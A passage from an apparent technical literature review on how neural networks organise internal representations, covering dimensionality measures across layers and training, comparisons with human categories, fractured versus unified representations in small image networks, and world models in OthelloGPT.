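Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, linked the peak to brain activity. Three people listened to 20 hours of podcasts in a scanner, and Cheng and Antonello predicted their brain activity from each layer of three sizes of OPT and one of Pythia. Within each model, a layer's intrinsic dimension correlated strongly with how well it predicted brain activity (0.85 to 0.96). In the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT, layer 17 predicted brain activity best, and the model's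 error in predicting the next token began to fall sharply from that layer. They conclude that models first build a rich description of the text and then narrow it down to a prediction.

Comparing layers within one model keeps width and training data constant, so neither can explain the differences between layers. But a higher-dimensional layer also gives a linear map more directions to fit with, whatever the extra dimensions contain. The result also depends on how dimensionality is measured, since Pythia's participation ratio had almost no correlation with how well its layers predicted brain activity (−0.05).

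Other work on the later layers fits the two-phase account. *Prediction-Centric Geometry in LLMs* (2026) reports that late layers shift sharply from processing the context to forming a prediction. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the information needed to predict the next token can fit in few dimensions even if the activation as a whole needs many. Whether a layer counts as compressed therefore depends on which information is measured.

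### Sentences with a known number of free choices

Nobody knows how many dimensions a good representation of ordinary text should have. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) therefore built sentences in which they controlled the number of independent choices. Their template had slots for adjectives, nouns and verbs, as in "The kind French doctor pets the small smooth brown dog". They filled each slot from a list of 50 words, and the full sentences had 17 words.

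In the most varied version, the researchers chose every word independently, which by their count gave 12 degrees of freedom. In the others, they chose neighbouring words together in groups of two, three or four, leaving six, four or three degrees of freedom. Word frequencies were the same in every version. The sentences test compositionality, which is how a sentence's meaning is built from its words and grammar, because a model could hardly have memorised such arbitrary combinations.

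In Pythia, Llama 3 and Mistral, sentences with more independent choices produced representations with more dimensions, both linear and intrinsic. Shuffling the words within each sentence raised the linear dimension, but the intrinsic dimension fell to a low range. The linear dimension also correlated closely with how well the compression program gzip could shrink the text, with rank correlations of 0.86 or higher in seven of nine models, while the intrinsic dimension did not. Because gzip detects only repeated strings of characters, Lee and colleagues conclude that linear dimension reflects the form of the text and intrinsic dimension its meaning.

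Changes during training support part of this interpretation. At the start, the intrinsic dimension of Pythia's representations depended on the number of choices even in shuffled sentences. After about 1,000 training steps, that dependence had mostly disappeared for shuffled sentences but remained for ordered ones. The models' scores on language tasks began to rise at about the same time. However, besides changing the meaning, shuffling makes sentences ungrammatical and unlike the training data, and either of these could also affect the intrinsic dimension.

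The study also covered Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The linear dimension, the number of directions needed to capture 99% of the variance, grew in proportion to layer width, while the average intrinsic dimension stayed in the tens. Lee and colleagues suggest that once models are good enough, they recover the same underlying degrees of freedom whatever their size.

Cheng and colleagues found a slightly different pattern, in which the peak rose across the Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. Most of the rise came between the two smaller models, and it was not proportional to width. They measured the peak for Wikipedia text rather than an average over layers, and used a different estimator. Neither result suggests that larger models use fewer dimensions.

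### Expansion and contraction during training

A model's representations might also become more compact as it learns. Li and colleagues tracked the final layer's effective rank and spectral decay through the training of OLMo 2 and Pythia models, using 15,000 passages of web text. Prediction error fell almost steadily, but these two measures went through three phases.

1. *Warm-up.* The representations quickly collapsed onto a few directions.
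2. *Expansion.* The effective rank then grew two- to threefold. In Pythia, the model's probabilities became more like those of a simple program that predicts the next token by looking up the longest matching phrase in the training data.
3. *Contraction.* The variance concentrated again along the leading directions. The resemblance to the look-up program levelled off, and most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, came in this phase.

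Expansion and contraction do not map neatly onto memorising phrases and then compressing them into general knowledge, though the sequence seems to fit that account and so appeals to people who think of understanding as compression. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, improved during both phases, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 showed signs of further expansion and contraction later in training. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

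They could reproduce all three phases in a small linear model only when some tokens were more common than others and there were fewer dimensions than tokens. The model separated the common tokens first, which expanded the representation. It then distinguished the rare ones mainly along directions it already used heavily, which concentrated the variance. This explanation doesn't require the model to discover an abstraction, so a contraction in a real model may not be a sign of one. The phases appeared in models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, so they are not limited to large models.

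A model can depend on many directions that contribute little to its effective rank, and the directions with the most variance are not necessarily the most useful. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten directions with the most variance, SciQ accuracy fell from 84% to 23% in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia and from 97% to 16% in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Removing the top directions instead had little effect.

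#### Contraction under reinforcement learning

Developers usually turn a language model into a chatbot by training it further. Li and colleagues tracked effective rank during this training in Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1. Effective rank rose when the model learned from example answers, and rose again when it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. It fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model is rewarded for correct answers that can be checked automatically, such as those to mathematics problems.

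After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more problems from a mathematics contest than its predecessor when both had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when both had 256. The later model was more compressed and more reliable, but it had lost some of the variety that occasionally led to a solution. Rate-distortion theory would predict this trade-off.

#### Dimension and performance

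Expansion and contraction do not reliably predict performance. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) describes 108 models trained under controlled conditions, and mainly examines the effective rank of the unembedding, the matrix that turns a model's final activation into a score for each token. The best models often had a high effective rank, but not on every task or with every training setup. Batch size (the number of examples per training step) and weight decay strongly affected effective rank. Other measures, including some taken on the final layer's representations, gave similar results. Differences in effective rank between two published models may therefore reflect training settings more than how well the models organise information.

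### Whether small models lose a geometry suited to prediction

Xu (2026), in *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, proposed a metric called Subspace PGA to capture what dimensions are used for, which a count of them leaves out. The unembedding matrix defines a readout subspace, a set of directions through which the final activation affects the scores of possible next tokens. Subspace PGA measures how well the distances between inputs at a given layer align with this subspace, compared with random subspaces of the same size. Roughly, a high value means that inputs lie far apart when they differ in ways that matter for the next token.

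Xu tested seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and three models from other families. In all of them, the middle layers aligned with the readout subspace better than with random subspaces, by 9 to 24 standard deviations at the peak. Pythia models with layers up to 1,024 dimensions wide gradually lost this alignment in their late layers during training, even though their predictions kept improving, while models at least 2,048 dimensions wide kept it.

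The proposed cause is a capacity bottleneck. In the small models, a few directions with very large variation moved away from the readout subspace during training. These directions dominated the distances between inputs and masked the structure useful for prediction. The alignment returned when Xu removed them, so the small models had kept that structure.

This is one of the more direct comparisons of size, because the Pythia models were all trained on the same data in the same order. But it compares just three small models with four larger ones from the same family, and none has a width between 1,024 and 2,048. The larger models also predict text better.

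The result is also provisional. In November 2026, Xu rewrote the preprint as *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* and dropped the metric and the claim about scale from the main text. The new version argues that distances can be a poor guide to what matters for prediction. After "She poured the milk into the", a model might assign "cup" and "glass" equal probability. Raising the score of "cup" by 1 and lowering that of "glass" by 1 changes the odds between them from even to about 88 to 12. Making the same changes to the scores of two very unlikely words would move the scores the same distance but have almost no effect on the prediction.

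Xu tested this on ten models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters by changing the final activation along the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. These changes moved the scores less than random changes of the same length, but on average they altered the prediction several times as much. The effect on the prediction varied a lot between texts, and it was larger than that of random changes in only 47–68% of them. Xu suggests that linear CKA, which depends on distances, could therefore treat two activations as nearly the same when they lead to different predictions, although the study did not test this on CKA. The same concern applies to Subspace PGA, because it also depends on distances.

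### Comparison with human categories

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, make the best-known case that language models compress too much. They digitised data from three classic 1970s psychology experiments, by Eleanor Rosch and by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, in which people rated how well an item fits a category. An orange, for instance, is a more typical fruit than a squash. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. The researchers compared the data with more than 40 models of 300 million to 72 billion parameters, plus Word2Vec and GloVe, two older systems that give each word a single fixed vector.

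#### Category boundaries and typical members

They grouped each model's word vectors with k-means, which divides data into a chosen number of compact clusters, and compared the clusters with the human categories. Their score, adjusted mutual information, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The average score was about 0.45 for the models' input vectors and about 0.55 for the vectors at each model's best layer. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters that reads text in both directions, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe came close to the best results of modern models.

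Model size made no systematic difference in English, but larger models did better when the items were translated into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. The researchers suggest that the small models were trained on too little text in those languages. The same explanation fits Karne's results for Serbian in Gemma 3.

The models were much worse at capturing which members of a category are typical. Shani and colleagues measured how close each word's vector was to its category's vector, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated this closeness with people's typicality ratings. At the input layer, the correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models of the kind used in chatbots. It was generally even weaker at the layers that best separated the categories.

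This is a narrow test of what the models represent. At the input layer, a model has not yet processed the word, so a single vector has to cover all of the word's meanings. A model might also encode how typical a robin is in some way other than closeness to the word "bird". A probe trained on typicality, or a direct question to the model, could give a different answer.

#### Which categories are more efficient

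To compare efficiency, Shani and colleagues scored each grouping C of the items X by

L = I(X; C) + β × D

I(X; C) is how many bits of information the grouping gives about an item's identity, and D is the average squared distance from each item's vector to the centre of its group. Lower scores count as more efficient. With β set to 1, the models' own clusters always scored lower than the human categories. The researchers conclude that models tend toward statistical compression, while people keep "inefficient" concepts because these concepts are more useful for flexible reasoning.

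The comparison favours the models because k-means chooses clusters to make D small. Suppose a model places four animals on a line, with a robin at 0, a sparrow at 1, a bat at 2 and a dog at 6. People group them as birds and mammals, but k-means puts the bat with the birds.

| Grouping | Bits | Distortion D | L (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin and sparrow; bat and dog | 1.00 | 2.13 | 3.13 |
| Robin, sparrow and bat; dog | 0.81 | 0.50 | 1.31 |

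The second grouping scores much better, but only because k-means, which produced it, minimises the same distances that the score penalises. K-means would have the same advantage if the positions came from people's own judgements of similarity. The score also adds bits to squared distances, so the relative weight of the two depends on the scale of the vectors. Doubling every vector would quadruple D and leave the bits unchanged.

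The result therefore shows only that human categories are not the most compact clusters in a model's space, not that models compress more than people do. Shani and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics do not capture every aspect of human concepts. They also found no correlation between L, their measure of efficiency, and performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

Human categories look far more efficient when researchers specify what the categories are for. *Evolution and Compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2026) used the information bottleneck to study colour names. People's colour vocabularies differ widely in complexity, but they are close to the best possible trade-off between simplicity and accurate communication. In the study, language models repeatedly learned and passed on artificial colour vocabularies that started out random. The vocabularies became more efficient,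 as they do with people, but only those from Gemini 2.0, the model best at learning from examples in its prompt, covered the wide range of complexity found in human languages. The other models settled on simple systems. Their oversimplification supports part of Shani and colleagues' conclusion, but the efficiency of human colour names contradicts the idea that human categories are inefficient in general.

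Larger models can also become more human-like in their behaviour. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports that when Pythia models and people continued the same stories, the larger models' continuations were closer to the human ones. This is compatible with the flat result for English categories, because predicting how a story continues takes much more than sorting single words into groups.

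### Compactness as a measure of coherence

The disorder that critics worry about, in which a model duplicates or splits concepts, can either lower or raise a layer's dimension as measured by effective rank. Suppose a layer stores two independent features with equal variance, so that its effective rank is 2. If it then stores a second copy of one of them, two-thirds of the variance lies along a single direction and the effective rank falls to about 1.9, so the redundant copy makes the layer look more compact. If the layer instead uses separate directions for "small" in English and "petit" in French, the effective rank is likely to rise.

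Intrinsic dimension has a related problem, which is that it can be the same for a tangled representation and an orderly one, because bending does not change it. A crumpled sheet of paper, for example, is still two-dimensional. The number of dimensions is also a poor guide to the number of features, because superposition lets a network represent more features than it has dimensions.

For these reasons, compactness alone can't measure coherence. It is more informative when two models have similar training settings and preserve the same distinctions equally well, because then the model with fewer dimensions has not become more compact by discarding information. Even then, researchers would need a test such as cross-condition generalisation to check whether the remaining dimensions represent size or number the same way across contexts.

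In the Pythia comparisons, larger models used more linear dimensions than smaller ones, and about the same number of intrinsic dimensions or more. If coherence were judged by compactness, larger models would be no more coherent than smaller ones, and less coherent by some measures.

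## Small networks whose every unit can be inspected

Counting dimensions doesn't show whether a representation is tangled or orderly, and a large language model has too many units to inspect one by one. Kumar and colleagues studied networks so small that one picture shows everything a network does. Based on their results, they proposed the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, which is that training towards a fixed objective tends to leave a network's concepts split and tangled.

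### Two networks that draw the same skull

Each network in the study converts the position of a pixel into a colour. Its inputs are the pixel's x and y coordinates, the distance from the centre, and a constant. Its outputs are hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces an image that shows the network's response to every input in the grid. Researchers can also map any hidden unit's activations by colouring each pixel according to the unit's activation there.

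The units apply various mathematical functions, some of which make regular patterns easy to build. For example, a unit that applies a bell curve to x has the same value at 0.5 and −0.5, so anything computed only from that unit and y is mirrored on the left and right.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 9,758 images that people published there between 2008 and about 2016. Users saw 15 images at a time and chose one or more as parents. The program then randomly changed the weights (the strengths of connections between units) in the parents' networks. The networks started small and grew as the program occasionally added units or connections. Users could continue from any published image and didn't have to aim for a particular picture.

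Kumar and colleagues wanted to compare a bred network that draws a skull with one trained by gradient descent, the usual method. In three attempts, gradient descent never reproduced the skull using the bred network's irregular wiring. So they rewrote the bred network as a standard one, with each layer fully connected to the next, and added units that pass a value along unchanged where a connection had skipped layers. The rewritten network computes the same function, so they knew that this architecture allows an orderly solution.

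They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps on all 256 × 256 pixels of the skull. Its final image looked the same as the original.

### What the hidden units and weights do

In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Separate units correspond to the overall shape of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The network uses only 24 distinct patterns, and its other units mostly pass these along. In the trained network, left-right symmetry appears only at the output. Its hidden units contain many more patterns, often with fine detail that looks nothing like a skull.

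Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. The image usually remained a recognisable skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the image and nearly always broke its symmetry.

They call the bred representation unified because both sides of the skull come mainly from the same information, and factored because its parts can vary separately. The trained one is fractured because it computes the two sides separately, and entangled because a change meant for one part also affects others. Two other images, a butterfly and an apple, gave similar results. In the bred apple network, one weight swings the stem around the top of the fruit, while in the trained one, weights that change the apple's size also change its stem. Networks with a more standard activation function were disorganised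 too, so the unusual functions alone do not explain the result.

When Sheppard and colleagues trained their own butterfly network by gradient descent, some of its units did capture the symmetry.

### Whether the disorder depends on the basis

Individual units are only one set of axes, or basis, for describing a layer's activations. The trained network might have an orderly code along directions that combine several units, yet look disorganised when its units are drawn one at a time. Kumar and colleagues checked for this in two ways.

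First, they redrew the trained skull network's layers along their principal components, the perpendicular directions in which the activations vary most. The patterns looked slightly more organised but were still very different from the bred network's. Second, they changed whole columns of weights in random directions, which is equivalent to rotating the axes at random and then varying one weight. The bred network still produced meaningful, symmetric variations, while the trained network still produced distortions.

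These checks make a hidden orderly basis less likely but don't rule it out. A random direction would almost never line up with its axes, so even if the trained network had one direction for the mouth and another for the eyes, a random change would mix them with many others and could spoil the image. The second check shows that the bred network tolerates arbitrary changes better than the trained one, but not that the trained network has no clean features. Neither check tests for more features than there are units, as a sparse autoencoder does.

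### Limits of the comparison

Each network learned a single image and saw every pixel of it during training, so it never had to predict unseen pixels, a task where a shared description of both sides would help. Language models constantly receive new text, so they have more to gain from reusing what they learn. The experiment also didn't vary network size or the amount of data, so it provides no direct evidence about the effect of either.

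The three examples come from thousands of published images. Kumar and colleagues also chose which weight changes to illustrate, but they tried to pick representative ones for both networks and published the full set. They cite a 2018 study by Huizinga and colleagues, which found similar organisation in many other Picbreeder networks. The bred skull network's organisation is therefore probably not a fluke, but three trained networks give little evidence of how often gradient descent produces such disorder.

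A larger concern is that breeding selected for much the same property that the weight changes test. In every generation, users chose which random mutations to continue from. A network whose mutations mostly ruined the image would have given them little to choose. Gradient descent received only the finished pixels, with no information about which variations of a skull people find meaningful. The comparison shows that the same output can have a much more orderly representation, but not that gradient descent would miss this representation if it had equally rich information.

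### The order of learning

Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the order in which the two networks acquired their structure. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, followed by a face-like image with eyes and a mouth, and later by the skull. Each new image could build on the regularities already present. The trained network was fitted directly to the skull image and learned the two sides separately. Once its output was correct, training put little pressure on it to merge them.

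Bred images often had such indirect histories. Earle and colleagues traced a picture of a car back to a picture of a frog, then an eye, and finally a face.

Kumar and colleagues apply this to language models using the example of arithmetic and calculus. A person learns arithmetic first, but a language model receives text about both at the same time. It has to predict the results of calculus problems before its arithmetic is reliable, so training may reward makeshift arithmetic that works only in calculus. Other subjects could produce their own versions of arithmetic. People can also ignore material they aren't ready for and later reorganise what they know, and Kumar and colleagues see no clear equivalent of either in current training.

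The argument is plausible, but the skull experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order. The bred network also grew from a small one, and the people guiding it may have preferred symmetric images. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that growth may have helped. They also cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used the same evolutionary algorithm to target fixed Picbreeder images without human guidance. The resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals, so having a fixed target may matter more than using gradient descent. A more direct test of order would use gradient descent to train one network on the skull's ancestors in sequence.

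#### Whether more data would bring unification

Kumar and colleagues concede that more data might solve the problem. They suggest training one network to draw two skulls, then four, eight and eventually trillions. At some point, the network might start to represent symmetry once for all the skulls, a change they call "holistic unification". This could resemble grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples only much later learns to solve new ones. But they acknowledge that more examples might just produce a more accurate network with more fractures. Even if unification happens, they expect it to fail at the frontiers of knowledge, where data is always scarce.

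This concession is about data and does not imply that a larger model would be more unified. Sheppard and colleagues cite Morris and colleagues (2026), who argue that language models memorise until the amount of data passes a threshold relative to model size, and only then begin to generalise. If unification works the same way, enlarging a model without adding data could delay it.

### Changing the depth and the wiring

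In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), Do, Shah and colleagues independently tested the same images and varied one aspect of network size, the number of layers. They first kept the wiring of a bred network, randomised its trainable weights and retrained it by gradient descent. With suitable settings, the units became partly orderly and many had symmetric patterns, but the network never recovered the original solution.

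They also trained fully connected networks and repeatedly removed units that nearly duplicated others in the same layer, retraining after each round. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining units had clearer, more symmetric patterns. Gradient descent can therefore find some of the structure that Kumar and colleagues were looking for, and redundant units may hide part of it.

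To measure order, Do and colleagues changed each remaining weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the image still showed, for example, a skull. The score was the share of weights for which it did. Three standard methods of removing weights scored zero on all three images, while removing duplicate units gave a positive score each time, although the final networks had the same number of weights. Order therefore seems to depend on which connections remain as well as how many. However, a network that no longer drew a recognisable skull would also score zero, so some of the difference could come from image quality.

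When they added or removed up to three layers, the score peaked at a different depth for each image and fell on either side, so deeper networks were not generally more orderly. They also report that the orderly units disappeared when one network had to draw three images. This is weak evidence against the idea that more data makes representations more unified, because the three images have much less in common than three skulls would.

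Do and colleagues also argue that width makes orderly solutions rarer. For an image that needs P building blocks, drawn by a network of width W and depth L, they give an upper limit on the share of accurate solutions that are orderly:

share ≤ W! / [(W − P)! × W^(P(L − 1))]

Do and colleagues conclude that this limit falls to zero as width grows, for any depth of at least two. But for three building blocks at a depth of two, which their theory recommends, the formula gives W(W − 1)(W − 2)/W³, which is 0.56 at a width of 6 and approaches 1 as the network gets wider. The limit does shrink with width in deeper networks, but it counts the available solutions without showing which ones training will reach, as they acknowledge. Their theory is therefore weak evidence that larger networks become more fractured.

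### Training networks towards regular representations

If gradient descent doesn't favour orderly representations by itself, researchers could change what it optimises. Sheppard and colleagues, who include two authors of the skull study, introduced a method that does this. They train a small second network, which they call a unified factored organizer (UFO), alongside the main one. It compresses the main network's activations into a few numbers, between two and four in their experiments, and then tries to rebuild them. The main network learns to minimise

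task error + λ × rebuilding error

so it has to do its task with activations that are easy to compress. The weight λ starts at zero and rises gradually, which gives the main network time to begin learning the task. The researchers also normalise the activations, because otherwise the main network could reduce the rebuilding error simply by shrinking them.

The second network learns only from the activations it already rebuilds best. Otherwise, it might adapt to the irregular ones and stop pushing the main network to change them. One version compresses each unit's activations over all inputs. Another, more practical for large datasets, compresses a whole layer's activations for each input.

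#### The butterfly

Sheppard and colleagues trained networks to draw the Picbreeder butterfly with and without the second network. When they used it, more units were symmetric or showed recognisable parts of the butterfly. The results varied with the random starting weights, and the two networks they present as successes drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

One of these networks also had many redundant units. Kumar and colleagues count redundancy as part of a fractured representation, so pushing activations to be regular does not necessarily unify the representation.

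#### Modular division

Sheppard and colleagues tested whether regular representations help learning by studying grokking, in which a network starts to solve unseen problems long after it has memorized its training examples. They trained a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. In this system 3 ÷ 5 is 20, because 5 × 20 = 100, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 97. They trained the model on half of the 9,312 possible problems and recorded how long it took to answer at least 99% of the other half correctly.

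The second network was applied to either hidden units or attention weights, which set how much the transformer draws on each earlier token. All the runs in the table used weight decay, and those that used only weight decay took 98,000 steps. Each figure is the median of eight runs.

| What the second network compressed | Learning from the best-rebuilt activations | Learning from all activations | Fixed at random |
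|---|---|---|---|
| Each hidden unit, over all problems | 48,000 | 79,000 | 92,000 |
| Each attention weight, over all problems | 8,000 | 38,000 | Only 1 of 8 runs succeeded |
| A layer's hidden units, for each problem | 31,000 | 59,000 | 41,000 |
| A layer's attention weights, for each problem | 13,000 | 41,000 | 33,000 |

The best version was about 12 times faster than weight decay alone. Without weight decay, it reduced the median from 1.255 million steps to 11,000, but two of its eight runs did not succeed within 4 million steps.

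Some of the benefit probably comes from compression of any kind, since a random second network that never learned also helped when it compressed whole layers. Selective learning was still faster in every comparison. Sheppard and colleagues found their settings by trial and error and used only one strength of weight decay, so the advantage over a carefully tuned baseline may be smaller. The figures are in training steps, so they don't include the extra computation for the second network.

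These results are the best evidence so far that more regular representations can help a network generalise. They also weaken the argument that an orderly representation requires a special order of learning, because gradient descent improved without breeding or a planned curriculum. Sheppard and colleagues tested the method only on small models and narrow tasks, so the results don't show that larger networks need such help.

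### From the skull to language models

Kumar and colleagues argue that a language model could resemble the trained skull network, with excellent answers and a disorganised interior. Their main historical example is GPT-3, which added pencils correctly but not chickens. GPT-4 added both. They suggest that GPT-4 may have merged its ways of adding, or may have had separate ways that covered more cases. Neither correct nor wrong answers can settle which explanation is right, because the skull network produces excellent answers despite its disorganised interior, and a model could misread one list while using the same addition procedure for both.

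Kumar and colleagues' examples from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model they tested in April 2025, have similar problems. The model correctly replaced the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list in all three trials, but failed all three times when the list contained the words of a sentence. For instance, when asked to replace "I" and leave "am" alone, it changed both, giving "You are". They infer that the model used different procedures for numbers and words, and that its grammar interfered with following instructions. But replacing "I" with "you" makes "am" ungrammatical, while replacing one number with another breaks no rule. The model could therefore have used the same replacement procedure for both, with its tendency to write grammatical English overriding that procedure in sentences.

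In another test, GPT-4o drew a man's hand with an extra thumb every time but never managed to draw an ape's hand with one. This is a better comparison because only one word of the request changed. Still, GPT-4o could have failed either because it uses a separate procedure for human hands or because it generally knows little about ape hands.

All of these tests used very few trials on models that are now old. Sheppard and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dong and colleagues, in which GPT-5's performance at following instructions fell by 18.3% after changes to the prompt that didn't affect its meaning. This is evidence of inconsistent behaviour, but we can't tell from it whether the model had duplicate mechanisms.

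#### Evidence from inside the models

Some evidence from inside language models favours the optimists. Sheppard and colleagues point to studies in which models arranged counts, days of the week and colours along regular, low-dimensional shapes. More directly relevant is Claude 3.5 Haiku's reuse of an addition feature in astronomical tables and academic citations, since a fractured model would lack this kind of sharing across contexts. But Kumar and colleagues cite Haiku, which adds along separate paths, and a model trained on the board game Othello as examples of models relying on heuristics.

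*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect models to represent independent things separately. For example, a table of probabilities for every combination of three independent dice has 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 entries, but tracking each die separately takes only 3 × 5 = 15 numbers, because each die's six probabilities add up to 1. Limited space in a model therefore favors tracking the dice separately. This argument applies more to entanglement than to fracture, since a model could track the dice separately and still duplicate the rules for using them.

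Sheppard and colleagues suggest that both sides may be right about different topics, because models may have unified representations where training data is plentiful and fractured ones where it is sparse. This would explain why failures disappear from common tasks, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test unless researchers specify in advance which topics have sparse data.

#### Tests that could settle the question

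*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points to a better test. It describes fracture as two representations that match in their observed outputs but respond differently to interventions. For the GPT-3 example, researchers could look for the features a model uses to add pencils, change them, and check whether its sums for chickens change in the same way. If they do, the two tasks share a mechanism. If only the pencil sums change, the mechanisms are at least partly separate. If the edit also disrupts grammar, then arithmetic and grammar are entangled when they should be independent.

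Researchers could also test for fracture by teaching a model a new method in one subject and measuring how far it carries over to others, including rare ones. Kumar and colleagues predict that a fractured model that learned a better method of arithmetic in calculus problems would not use it in physics. To study scale, researchers could repeat the test on models of several sizes trained on the same text. If larger models learned the method as well as smaller ones in the original subject but applied it more fully in others, that would be evidence that representations become more unified as models grow. If larger models solved more problems in every subject but carried the method over no better, their success would more likely come from broader coverage.

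## Tests against known rules and for consistent answers

For most of what language models do, nobody knows exactly what a good internal mechanism should look like. Board games, street maps and planetary orbits are easier to study because people know the rules behind them. Researchers can train a network on examples and check whether it has learned a world model, an internal model of the situation that produced the examples.

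### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict legal moves from the moves so far. The network, OthelloGPT, received only the names of squares, such as A4, without a board or the rules.

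The researchers trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves. The move it ranked highest was illegal in 0.01% of positions, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To check whether it had memorised games, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That version's error rate was only 0.02%.

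They then trained probes to read the colour of each square from the network's activations. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. Slightly more complex nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, but 26% of the time on an untrained network. When the researchers edited the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, they could change the predicted moves to fit the altered board. The network therefore used the encoded board to predict moves.

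The linear probes failed because the researchers had labelled the discs as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that linear probes can read the board if they classify discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) puts the accuracy of these probes above 99% from the fourth layer onwards. Converting "mine" to "black" also requires information about whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't combine the two facts in the way required. A representation can look tangled because a researcher describes it in the wrong terms, which is also a reason for caution about the trained skull network.

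#### Many narrow rules

The probes don't show how the network works out the board. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues looked for the rules it uses and found many that each cover only a small part of the board. Under one of them, if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network is more likely to treat B4, C4 and D4 as that player's discs. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the error.

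The network recognises legal moves partly through neurons that each detect a few patterns around a particular square. Othello has 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal. For about three-quarters of them, Lin and colleagues found a neuron in layers 4 to 6 that detected the pattern almost perfectly. The network has therefore learned the rule about trapping discs many times, for different squares, instead of once for the whole board. The researchers' best guess is that it uses a collection of independent rules of thumb, though they could not rule out that it also uses a single compact algorithm.

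Singh and colleagues tried to describe the neurons automatically with short chains of yes-or-no questions about the board, which worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. They then switched off the neurons for one pattern that made a move legal. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions, compared with 0.8% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore behave as described, but the network usually has other ways of finding the move.

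This looks like the fracture that Kumar and colleagues describe, but readers of the post by Lin and colleagues raised a serious objection. A simple program for checking moves also performs a long series of local checks, which would look like unrelated rules if a computer ran them all at once. A transformer can hardly avoid working in parallel, because updating the board move by move takes up to 60 steps and OthelloGPT has eight layers. Many local rules may therefore be close to the best solution it can implement. Separate copies still have a drawback, because if the rule for trapping discs changed, the network might have to relearn it square by square.

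It is uncertain whether larger networks are better at combining narrow rules into general ones. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work that found a linear representation of the Othello board even in a one-layer transformer, and a stronger one in deeper networks. But a stronger representation of the board could still come from narrow rules. Lin and colleagues suspect that OthelloGPT is much too large for the game, and so has room to memorise rules that a smaller network would have to combine. One reader suggested instead that a much larger network might integrate its rules better. Training networks of several sizes on the same games would test both ideas.

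Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability OthelloGPT gives to illegal moves rises during a game and reaches 7.1% by move 58. The 0.01% error rate is much lower because it counts only cases where the model's first choice is illegal. Rules of thumb would produce small errors like these, although late positions may also be harder for other reasons. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a “World Model”?* (2025) treats such cases as a mixture, in which a world model explains part of a network's behaviour and rules of thumb explain the rest.

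### Whether a model recognises the same situation

The share of a model's moves that are legal is a weak test of its world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. Almost every move is legal until late in the game, so a model that always picked a column at random, without using any information about the board, would choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

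Their alternative applies to any system with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In Othello, the state is the position on the board and whose turn it is. For a taxi ride, it is the current intersection and the destination. A classic result in computer science, the Myhill–Nerode theorem, implies that any two different states (in the simplest description of the system) differ in which sequences of moves can follow. The difference may appear only after many moves, so checking one move at a time can miss it. Vafa and colleagues therefore look at what they call the boundary between two states:

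boundary(q₁, q₂) = the shortest continuations that are valid from q₁ but not from q₂

They estimate the model's own boundary by giving it two sequences and comparing the continuations it accepts after each. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 1%. This leads to two tests:

- **Compression.** The two sequences lead to the same state, so the model should accept the same continuations after both, and its boundary should be empty.
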